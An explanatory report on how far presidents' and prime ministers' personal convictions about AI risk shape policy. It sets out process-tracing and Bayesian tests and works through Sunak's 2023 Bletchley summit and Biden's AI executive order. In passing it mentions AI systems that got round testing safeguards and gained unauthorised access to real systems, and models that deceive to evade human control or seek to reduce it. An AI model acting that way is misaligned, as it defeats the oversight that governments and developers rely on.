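# Heads of government's personal convictions about AI risk as a driver of policy

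## What personal conviction means and how its influence can be tested

Since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have personally taken part in international talks about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They have hosted summits, signed joint appeals and texted one another about rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers they discuss range from cyberattacks to existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Journalists and former aides often attribute a leader's response to the leader's beliefs, such as one president's fear of AI or another's view that the worry is overblown.

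It is hard to establish how much those beliefs shape policy, because outsiders can observe only what a leader says and does. Leaders can gain by sounding either worried or confident about AI. Worry looks responsible and gives a country with no leading AI company a part to play, while confidence pleases investors. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Wall Street Journal that "there are leaders that step forward," and contrasted them with an American president who, in his account, cares only about beating China (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Støre may be sincere, but the contrast also flatters him, so his remarks alone are not enough to tell whether he believes it.

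Personal conviction is what a leader believes about AI's dangers or promise, as distinct from what the office, party or country gains when the leader says it. Framing is how a leader presents AI in public, which may not match the private belief.

Britain held a summit on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The leaders of the G7 met at Évian in June 2026. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders issued a joint appeal, published on the Finnish presidency's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Paris Call followed in November 2026.

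### Who counts as a leader

In this report, a leader is the person who directs a country's executive or its foreign policy, whatever their title. Rishi Sunak was a head of government in the strict sense, and American presidents head both state and government. Emmanuel Macron, Xi Jinping and Alexander Stubb are heads of state who work alongside a prime minister or premier, and they are included because they lead their countries' foreign policy.

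France's *Constitution of October 4, 1958* gives the president the power to negotiate and ratify treaties (Article 52) and makes the president the guarantor of national independence and respect for treaties (Article 5). Finland's president has a narrower power. According to the president's website, the president leads foreign policy "in co-operation with the Government" and decides on the country's foreign policy initiatives. The Government does the preparatory work and handles most European Union business, and Parliament must confirm Finland's entry into international obligations. Both President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed the September call.

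The Congressional Research Service, in *China's Political Institutions and Leaders in Charts*, traces Xi's authority to the post of general secretary of the Communist Party and calls the state presidency "largely honorary". The party decides policy and the state implements it, as the Asia Society explains in *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Cabestan (2022), in *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission, listed the party commissions that Xi chaired, including those for foreign affairs, national security and cybersecurity. But Cabestan added that holding so many posts had compelled Xi to delegate both the formulation and the execution of foreign policy to trusted aides, and that the party's top committee probably just endorses what the Foreign Ministry has prepared. For all the leaders considered here, then, holding every relevant post does not rule out that the leader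 merely approved someone else's idea.

### Five things a belief might explain

The claim "Macron's views shaped AI diplomacy" is too vague to test. A leader's conviction might explain why an initiative existed, when it happened, what it was about, how strong its commitments were, or whether it lasted. Even for a single event, conviction can explain some of these and not others.

The G7 leaders meet every year and the chair rotates, so France would have hosted a summit in 2026 under any president. Macron's beliefs therefore cannot explain why the Évian summit took place and can hardly explain its date. At most, they explain how much of the agenda went to AI. By contrast, no regular schedule required the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, so someone had to want it for it to happen.

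A single leader's belief should have the least influence on a policy's strength, because other governments, legislatures and companies all have a say in it. The September call asked United Nations member states to "explore creating an international institution", which does not bind them to create one. The signatories may have been only mildly worried, or some may have been very worried and settled for wording that the most reluctant would sign.

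How long a leader's influence lasts depends largely on what the leader leaves behind. Several governments have set up an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Because an institute has staff and a budget, it may outlive its founder's term more easily than a promise in a communiqué. If it survives under a successor who does not share the founder's worry, that is mixed evidence for the influence of personal conviction, because the founder's decision had a lasting effect but something other than the founder's belief kept the institute going.

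### Whether the act mattered and whether the person did

Fred Greenstein, an American political scientist who wrote on personality in politics, distinguished two questions about a leader's influence. Action dispensability is whether the outcome would have been the same if the leader had not acted, and actor dispensability is whether somebody else in the same position would have acted in the same way.

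Suppose that a summit would not have taken place unless a certain prime minister had sent the invitations. The prime minister's action mattered, but if the leader of the opposition would have sent the same invitations in the same month, it did not matter which of them was in office, and the prime minister's beliefs, however deeply held, do not explain the summit. Even if the opposition leader would not have sent them, the difference may have nothing to do with either politician's view of AI. People also differ in ambition, in their friendships with technology executives and in their appetite for hosting summits, and any of these could explain why only one of the two would have acted.

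Many scholars of international relations doubt that individual leaders matter enough to be worth studying. Byman and Pollack, who reject that view, summarise it as the claim that the international system, domestic politics and institutions "drown out the small voices of individual leaders". Good Authority, a website on political science, offers a more useful rule. Leaders are interchangeable in routine business, and also when the "room is on fire", as the political scientist Robert Jervis put it, because everybody runs for the door. Different leaders often choose differently in situations between those extremes, where there are several reasonable options.

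AI policy in 2023 seems to fall clearly in the middle ground, where a leader's beliefs can affect policy, because there was little precedent and experts disagreed in public. If AI incidents become more alarming in later years, a leader's personal alarm will explain less of the response, because even an unworried leader would react to them.

### Timing, cost, substitution and rival causes

The timing test checks whether a leader's belief was on record before the policy credited to it. If the worry first appears in the speech that launches the policy, speechwriters may have supplied it to suit the launch. The policy may even have caused the worry, because a leader who has agreed to chair a summit on AI will sit through a lot of alarming briefings. For similar reasons, Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, advises researchers to begin with a good narrative or a timeline.

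The cost test checks whether the leader acted on the belief despite political or economic harm. A politician who only wants to look responsible will tend to stop once that harm begins, so a leader who turns away a large investor or overrules the finance ministry gives better evidence than one who makes a speech. The harm has to fall on the leader in question, and a leader risks little by demanding compulsory tests for frontier models in a country where nobody builds them. The test also applies to a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated, who shows that conviction most clearly by holding to it after it has become unpopular.

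The substitution test is whether another plausible holder of the same office would have done the same. "Plausible" means the runner-up in the party contest or the likely winner of the next election. Nobody can re-run 2023 with a different prime minister, as Good Authority concedes of all such questions. But observers can look at what rivals were saying at the time, what officials had already drafted and what the successor did. Statistical studies also measure leaders' effects across many countries.

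The last step is to check whether advisers, companies, public opinion, incidents or national interest could explain the policy instead. The timing test should be applied to each of these causes too. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation, and that all three wanted independent testing. The leaders' call two months later included independent evaluation, so company lobbying is a possible explanation for that item. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) covered pleas for strict limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made on the same day in December, too late to explain anything in the call. The call's signatories themselves cited warnings from scientists and executives,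 and recent cases of AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

### What makes evidence weak or decisive

In political science, process tracing is the close study of evidence from inside a single case. Its standard vocabulary comes from Stephen Van Evera of MIT, who writes in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* that a test is strong when its prediction is both certain and unique. A prediction is certain if it must come true when the explanation is right, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of test, and Collier later worked out what each implies for the competing explanations.

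| Kind of test | Certain? | Unique? | If the explanation passes | If it fails | An example about a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slight support; rivals slightly weaker | Slight doubt | The leader gives a worried speech |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Some support; rivals somewhat weaker | The explanation is dead | The leader had heard of the danger before ordering the policy |
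| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Strong support; rivals much weaker | Some doubt | The leader pays a heavy price to act on the danger |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The explanation holds and rivals fall | The explanation is dead | A full and honest record of why the leader chose the policy |

Van Evera's example of a hoop test is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. Being out of town clears a suspect, but being in town doesn't prove guilt. The timing test is similar but weaker, because a leader may have worried privately for months before anyone recorded it. Mahoney observes that doubts like this reduce both hoop tests and smoking-gun tests to straw-in-the-wind tests. Most evidence about leaders' minds is open to such doubts.

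Accepting political losses to act on AI risk is the strongest evidence of conviction among these tests, but a leader's failure to do so should not count for much. A sincere leader may never face a choice that requires such a sacrifice. Van Evera also warns that a true explanation can fail a very hard test when an opposing force hides its effect. For example, a hostile parliament could keep a worried prime minister from taking any action that would show this conviction.

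Collier illustrates the method with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse turns out to have killed its trainer. Holmes solves the case mostly by elimination, using hoop tests to clear two other suspects before a few straws in the wind point to the horse. Elimination works there because there was only one killer, but a leader's policy can have several causes operating together. *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett 2014) gives the example of a sneeze, which may come from a cold, an allergy, a bright light or several of these at once. Similarly, finding that companies lobbied for a policy does not show that the president was indifferent to the danger, and ruling out lobbying would not show that the president cared.

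### A worked example

Bennett argues for putting numbers on such judgements using Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a claim in light of evidence. The rule takes an initial probability that the claim is true, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The second number divided by the third is the likelihood ratio, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless. In Bennett's example, an explanation starts at 40%, and the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong, which gives a ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73%, while looking for it and not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%.

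Now imagine a leader who may or may not be sincerely worried about AI, with the chances at 50% to start. All the figures here are assumptions. The leader gives a worried speech. A sincere leader would do so with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.6, since the speech goes down well. The new probability of sincerity is

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%.

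Then the leader does something costly. A sincere leader would do it with probability 0.5, an insincere one with probability 0.1:

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 88%.

The speech raised the estimate by ten points, and the costly act raised it by twenty-eight. The speech had a small effect because an insincere leader would probably have given it too. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, compared with 5 for the costly act.

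Many speeches could in principle make up for that, since Bennett notes that weak tests can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Four independent speeches of this quality would be about as strong a test as the one costly act. But a leader's speeches are not independent, because the same staff write them from the same brief. Evidence that follows entirely from earlier evidence adds nothing, so the tenth warning may tell us nothing new. A speech can even count against sincerity. Before a frightened electorate, an opportunist might be more likely than a sincere worrier to give a frightening speech. The ratio would then drop below 1, and the speech would be a reason to doubt the leader's sincerity even though it is consistent with it.

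Given these numbers, silence would be more informative than speech. If the leader had every opportunity to voice concern and never did, the estimate would fall from 50% to 20%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1. If the act was partly for show, or a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, so that an insincere leader would have done it with probability 0.3, the final figure drops from 88% to 71%. The starting point matters too, since a sceptic who began at 20% and kept the original 0.1 would end at about 65%. Some methodologists object that such numbers give a false sense of precision, and Bennett admitted in 2014 that no full-scale study had yet used them. Bennett replies that anyone who draws a conclusion from the evidence is making these assumptions anyway, and that writing them down lets other people see them. That seems right. The 88% is worth very little as an estimate, but the calculation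 is useful because it shows that two people who disagree about a leader's sincerity should be arguing about how likely an insincere leader was to make that sacrifice.

### From sincerity to influence

Even overwhelming evidence that a leader's worry is sincere does not show that it changed policy. In the example, the probability that the leader is sincere is 88%. If there is also a 70% chance that an unworried holder of the same office would have adopted the same policy, because officials had it ready or allies were pressing for it, then the probability that this leader's worry made the difference is at most 0.88 × 0.3, or about 26%. Certainty about the leader's sincerity would raise that only to 30%. Past a certain point, more evidence of sincerity is almost useless, and researchers need to focus on the substitution test.

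Influence does not need sincerity either. A summit that a prime minister calls out of vanity brings the same ministers into the same room.

To connect a belief with a policy, a researcher has to find the steps between them. Van Evera illustrates this with the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. If the impact set off forest fires across the globe, as one version holds, there should be soot in sediment of the right age worldwide. For a leader's conviction, the steps would be an instruction, then a change in officials' plans, then the policy. Evidence of these steps would be drafts from before and after the leader intervened, or a minute recording that the leader overruled the department and gave the danger from AI as the reason. Governments release such papers late, if at all. For events as recent as the Bletchley summit and its successors, most of what is public consists of speeches,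 official statements and what aides have chosen to tell reporters.

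## Rishi Sunak and the 2023 Bletchley summit: the order of events

Rishi Sunak was the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. In late March 2023 his government promised to regulate AI lightly, and ten weeks later he announced the first world summit on AI safety. His office, No 10, published something at nearly every step in between, so readers can check what Sunak had said about the dangers before each decision.

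### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates concern among some people in Britain about catastrophic AI risks to about 2012, when DeepMind and other London companies began to produce impressive results. Regulators at the time were discussing bias and discrimination instead, and by 2022 ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy. The white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made this formal policy, with existing regulators each handling AI in their own sector. That month Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Politico put the two events together in the headline "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm", which the Institute for Government (2023)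 later cited.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was apparently the first time No 10 had used the phrase "existential threats", and Silicon UK ran the headline *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*. But Sunak shared authorship of the statement with the three companies. In his own post that evening, which the technology site EM360Tech reproduced, he wrote about growing the economy and British "international leadership", and mentioned danger only by saying that AI had to be "done safely and securely". Even so, Blewett (2023), in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss 'existential threats' and disinformation fears*,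 wrote that Sunak "has been hardening his tone" less than two months after the white paper.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while he was in Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited a warning from the previous week, in which "dozens of leading experts" had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. Five days later, at London Tech Week, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", and announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early access to their models for safety research.

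By October his officials were circulating a draft communiqué. Bloomberg reported that the draft, dated 16 October, warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and of systems that might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*).

Sunak gave his main speech on the subject, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), at the Royal Society on 26 October. He quoted the experts' warning from the spring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He called loss of control a danger only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". Later in the speech he announced an AI safety institute and ruled out early legislation, saying, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

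The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, every country present, including the United States and China, signed a statement about the risks. On the second day, the government launched the institute. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that new technology brings new dangers and that leaders have a duty to address them, adding, "That is why I called this Summit".

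### Who was worried first

If Sunak's worry about AI risk caused the summit, there should be signs of that worry before 7 June. His earliest relevant meeting on record was with OpenAI on 13 February 2023. It is in a Cabinet Office list reproduced in *Advice Letter* (2025), which the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the body that vetted former ministers' jobs, wrote about Sunak's application to work for Microsoft. Officials listed two topics for the meeting, a demonstration by OpenAI of a model that could handle more than text and how public services might use AI, and recorded nothing about risk.

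The same list has Sunak discussing "the opportunities and risks" of frontier AI with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April, which would put his concern a month earlier than previously thought. The date is probably an error for 24 May. A second *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, about a job at Anthropic, states that Sunak met the company only once in office outside large events, and that this was the May meeting.

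Sunak's concern about extreme risk is first recorded at a meeting with executives on 24 May, two weeks before he announced the summit. The best account of the meeting is in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite conversation about what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised the executives by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit and got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release.

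This testimony is valuable because it describes the prime minister raising the danger in private, where he had no voters to impress. It also counts against the simplest account of company influence, in which the executives came to Downing Street and frightened him, because he or whoever briefed him already had the concern when they arrived.

But the account conflicts with the date of the declaration, which came out in the week after the meeting, as the government's release of 7 June shows. Perhaps the executives had already signed it and Sunak had heard about it in advance, since organisers collect signatures before they publish. Or perhaps the two sources, speaking some twenty months later, had merged the meeting with what followed. If so, the invitation to a summit that nobody had yet announced may also belong to a later conversation. If they remembered correctly, the summit was already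 planned on 24 May, and the published declaration cannot have prompted it, although the government cited it as a reason. On that reading, Sunak's worry and his plan are first recorded on the same day, so the timing test cannot show which came first.

Sunak always said his concern came from the people developing AI. In June he pointed to the pioneers of AI, and in October he said that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of the risks. Such warnings were common that spring. Besides the March letter, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had left Google in May and called some of the dangers "quite scary". In the week of the Downing Street meeting, Altman asked for an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes. An adviser may well have persuaded the prime minister, but none of the participants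 names one in their accounts. Most likely, researchers and company chiefs raised the alarm in public and Sunak took it up within weeks.

That is compatible with real conviction, since most people get their beliefs about technical dangers from experts. But it makes the timing test easy to pass, because by the end of May any head of government who read the newspapers had access to the same warnings. The White House had met AI chief executives almost three weeks before Sunak did. Its *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials shared their concerns about the risks with four companies on 4 May, and that Biden dropped by.

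### What the worry cost

In October Sunak said he had "already invested £100m in a new taskforce", more than any other country had spent on AI safety. The comparison seems fair, since TIME put the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart.

The taskforce's £100m is weaker evidence of Sunak's conviction than it looks, because the government committed it before he had voiced any worry in public. The taskforce dates from April 2023, when its purpose was only partly safety. In the May statement Sunak and the executives mentioned the £100m in connection with using AI to improve public services, and added that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety". In June the government still described its job as helping to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". By October Sunak was presenting the whole sum as safety spending. This change of purpose may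 be the clearest trace of his influence in the accounts, although a prime minister can change the purpose of £100m much more easily than he can find the money.

The safety money was also small compared with what Sunak was spending to speed the technology up. It was about 3% of the total he listed in the same speech: almost £1bn for a supercomputer, £2.5bn for quantum computers and a further £100m for using AI against incurable diseases.

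Inviting China carried a political risk. Sunak acknowledged in the speech that some people wanted China left out, but argued that no serious strategy could ignore a leading AI power. That reasoning fits someone who thinks the danger is real and global, since a prime minister who wanted only a pleasant meeting of allies could have avoided the argument. But a text signed by both Washington and Beijing was a much bigger diplomatic achievement than one without China, so an ambitious host with no fear of AI might have taken the same risk. The row that some expected never amounted to much, and Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an analysis for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that Sunak had withstood it.

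He also accepted some ridicule, including from his own side of politics. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested in the conservative Spectator that "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs responded to the speech in *AI overregulation risks human progress*, warning that "fear mongering" could badly damage a young industry. Before the summit, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, reported criticism of its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks" and observed that Sunak had "doubled down". Gill thought Sunak should be taken at his word that the subject mattered, partly because the summit was so unlikely to win votes. Sunak's persistence despite the ridicule is the best evidence of his sincerity from 2023, though he had to endure only a few days of mockery.

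Sunak did not propose a binding law, which would have been a bigger commitment. His two reasons were that Britain had done well by encouraging innovation and that governments cannot write sensible laws for something they do not fully understand. The CBI (2023), the main business lobby, welcomed the promise the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the second reason, saying that researchers had already done much work on how AI systems behave and how to reduce their social and ethical risks.

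The absence of a law tells us little about whether Sunak believed what he said about AI risk. He had said that catastrophe was unlikely, that experts disagreed about it and that nobody yet understood the models well. Somebody with those views would fund testing first and legislate later, if at all. He also told the Royal Society that a speech about AI's opportunities was "the one in my heart I really want to give", and his conviction about AI's promise seems to have been at least as strong as his worry. Together, the two would lead to the policy he chose, but so would a simple wish to keep the industry happy.

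### Brexit, legacy and the technology industry

Even a prime minister with no strong feelings about extinction had good reasons to hold this summit. After leaving the European Union in 2020, Britain needed a field it could lead. The June release argued that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely", and that Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes of a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The following week, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), Sunak was due to tell technology leaders that he wanted to make Britain the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation.

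National ambition can also explain the choice of subject. The EU was already writing detailed rules for AI products, and the largest companies were American. No government had yet taken the lead on the safety of frontier models, and Britain had an asset there because DeepMind is based in London. An official looking for a role for Britain might have recommended the Bletchley agenda without being personally alarmed about AI.

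The argument that Sunak was seeking a legacy rests on timing. He had perhaps a year left before an election. Gill suggested that leading the world's response to AI might be his best chance of being remembered, as well as a welcome distraction from problems at home, and that this could explain why he hurried to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. The summit opened less than five months after it was announced. However, a leader who was sincerely worried about AI would also have hurried, because he too would have been about to lose the power to call a summit.

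Sunak was also close to the technology industry. He told the appointments committee that he had spent 14 years in finance, including work with technology companies, and had taken a business degree at Stanford, in Silicon Valley. In office he met OpenAI, Google, Apple, Oracle, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and many others. The announcement of the summit came with approving quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and a Microsoft vice-president, and with news that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain. On the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, a conversation Gill found "oddly deferential". Sunak admired these people and wanted their investment. That explains very well why the commitments were voluntary, but it is a weaker explanation of why he asked some of them, in private, about the end of the world.

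Together, these causes make it more likely than it first appears that Sunak would have held the summit even if he had not been worried about AI risk. There is little evidence on the substitution test. The most likely alternative to Sunak was Keir Starmer, whose Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies with the most powerful models, so he might have gone further than Sunak in legislating. Nothing suggests that he would have called a summit in 2023, and no other government did.

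### Sunak since leaving office

Sunak lost the election in July 2024. In October 2025 the appointments committee published its advice on his taking paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He told the committee he would advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and donate the pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee barred him from lobbying the British government for either company until two years after he left office. It found no sign that he had made any decision as prime minister in the hope of a job, and concluded that the Anthropic role could not reasonably be seen as a reward.

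These posts fit both the cynical explanation and a sincere one. The cynics seem to have predicted them, since Gill reported speculation in November 2023 that Sunak might want a role in Silicon Valley if he lost, as the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg had taken at Meta. But somebody who cared deeply about AI would also want to work at an AI company, especially Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety. Giving the pay away removes the most obvious selfish motive, although access and standing are valuable too. He does not seem to have needed the money. Morris noted in *Ex-UK Prime Minister Takes on Big Tech Advisory Roles* that he also advised Goldman Sachs and had earned more than £150,000 each for some speeches.

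At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Sunak praised India's optimism about AI, contrasted it with Western anxiety and urged governments to build trust by using AI in public services, according to Eastern Eye's *India well positioned to lead AI adoption with deep talent pool* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him telling chief executives that speed of adoption is "everything", and that "my work with the two technology companies has left me even more convinced" of how much, and how fast, AI would change things. By his own account, then, some of his present conviction developed after he took those jobs, and partly because of them.

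Sunak still argues for outside scrutiny of AI companies. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking abilities, he said that "we shouldn't rely on companies to mark their own homework", according to DESIblitz's *Rishi Sunak warns AI is Cutting Jobs for Young People*. He had used nearly the same words at the Royal Society. This time he was talking about a company that was paying him, though he also credited it with letting the British institute test the model first.

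The longest statement of Sunak's later views is his interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*. Elliott describes AI as the issue Sunak cares about most. Sunak had been taking online courses and building his own AI tool to summarise podcasts. He said that a prime minister can get only a handful of personal priorities through the system and that AI should be one of them. He added, "I wish I had done more on it", by which he meant preparing the country for economic change. The dangers he discussed were jobs disappearing faster than new ones arrive, and a lack of trust that might lead Western countries to regulate, ban or ignore the technology. Extinction and loss of control do not come up in the article.

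This may reflect the industry's influence on a former worrier, but what Sunak says in 2026 is also much like the government's discussion paper of October 2023. That paper, which Gill quoted at the time, said "the overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI. Sunak's later career suggests both sincerity and self-interest, since he plainly cares about AI and spends his free time on it, but his emphasis also suits the companies he advises. It gives much less support to the idea that fear of extinction was ever his main motive.

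### What the sequence lets one credit to Sunak

Sunak has a strong claim to credit for the summit taking place. In 2025, the Cabinet Office told the appointments committee that he was "the main driving force" behind it, and officials serving a Labour government had no obvious reason to flatter a Conservative. They did not explain his motives, though. His worry about AI risk probably contributed, together with ambition for Britain and for himself.

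The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the warnings about AI the following spring made a summit conceivable in 2023, and the approaching election made it urgent. These events influenced the summit's date more than Sunak's beliefs did.

The strongest evidence that Sunak's personal conviction shaped the summit is his choice of subject. He chose the most extreme risks and kept to them when critics objected. If he had wanted only prestige or investment, he could have chosen growth, skills or medical research, which would have pleased the industry and spared him the jokes. Conviction is still only a partial explanation, because the theme came from researchers and company chiefs and suited a country looking for a role that no other had taken.

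Sunak's worry about AI led to little beyond voluntary promises. After the June announcement, British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, to examine the systems more deeply. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. TIME reported that officials privately called the request a mistake and thought it more important to keep the companies friendly. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the details "light". Sunak's other conviction, that government should not stifle innovation, and Britain's limited power over American companies explain this outcome better than his worry does.

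Sunak left behind the institute and a series of summits, which South Korea and France had already agreed to host next. He can take credit for founding the institute, though not for its survival. It was still operating two prime ministers later, under a slightly different name, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read from the institute's letter to him while answering MPs' questions in November 2026.

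## Joe Biden's alarm about AI: the accounts of his aides

Joe Biden, the Democratic president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Sunak had explained his worries about AI in a major speech, but most of what the public knows about how Biden became worried comes from a few aides who talked to reporters.

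### What the aides said

The fullest account is *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press story by Boak and O'Brien (2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order, told them that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of somebody's speech into a whole invented conversation. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

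Biden's council of science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and so did his cabinet. One scientist told him that AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another showed him how it could model extreme floods. On 26 October, a meeting to settle his executive order on AI was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

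One weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, said, "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI before ..."

Reed's sentence is loosely built and probably half a joke. The words "already" and "more" imply that Biden was worried beforehand, and Reed did not mention the order.

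Other outlets soon used the remark to suggest that the film had helped prompt the order. Two days after the signing, Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Later in the article they conceded that it was unclear when he had watched it and that the order had been months in the making. Military.com ran the headline *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023). The conservative site The Blaze went furthest, in *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order*, by attributing that claim to Biden's "chief of staff". Reed was the deputy, and his quoted words contain no such claim. The Independent wrote only that Hollywood had "added to" Biden's concern. All of these stories rely on Reed's remark, so they add no evidence beyond it.

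### What the film could have changed

Work on the order was already under way when the film opened on 12 July 2023. About three weeks earlier, Diamond had reported for CNN, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that the White House was preparing executive orders and expected the leading AI companies to announce safety commitments in July. Senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since the spring.

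Even earlier, in the first week of April, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) reported Biden's public warning to technology companies. On 4 May, he dropped in on the chief executives visiting the White House and told them, according to Diamond, that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

The companies' voluntary commitments grew out of that May meeting. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of Reed, officials told the executives to come back within a month with ideas for rules, and Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text they would accept. On 21 July seven companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Only one weekend fell between the opening of the Tom Cruise film and that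 announcement, so the text must have been nearly finished even if Biden watched the film that weekend.

The film is slightly more likely to have influenced the order, because Biden signed it three and a half months after the film opened. The film might have prompted an added clause or made Biden more insistent. The passage closest to its plot is in the order's definition of the most powerful models, which mentions systems that could evade human control through deception. No aide has connected that passage with Biden. Aides said he feared fakes and fraud. The Entity imitates a team member's voice, so the film may have reinforced a fear he already had.

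### Reagan and *WarGames*

In one well-documented case, a film affected American policy on computers. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, at Camp David on its opening weekend in June 1983, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, reports that at a White House meeting a few days later Reagan summarised the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers.

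In that case, one can trace the effect from the president's question to the general's answer, then through the paperwork to the policy. Nobody has described Biden asking such a question after watching his film, or ordering anyone to look into it. The lack of such an account is only weak evidence, since Kaplan was writing 33 years after the event and most of Biden's papers are still closed.

The two presidents also started from different positions. Vessey's quick reply suggests that somebody in the government already understood the danger, but that no president had asked about it. By July 2023 Biden's staff had been working on AI for months, so a film could add much less.

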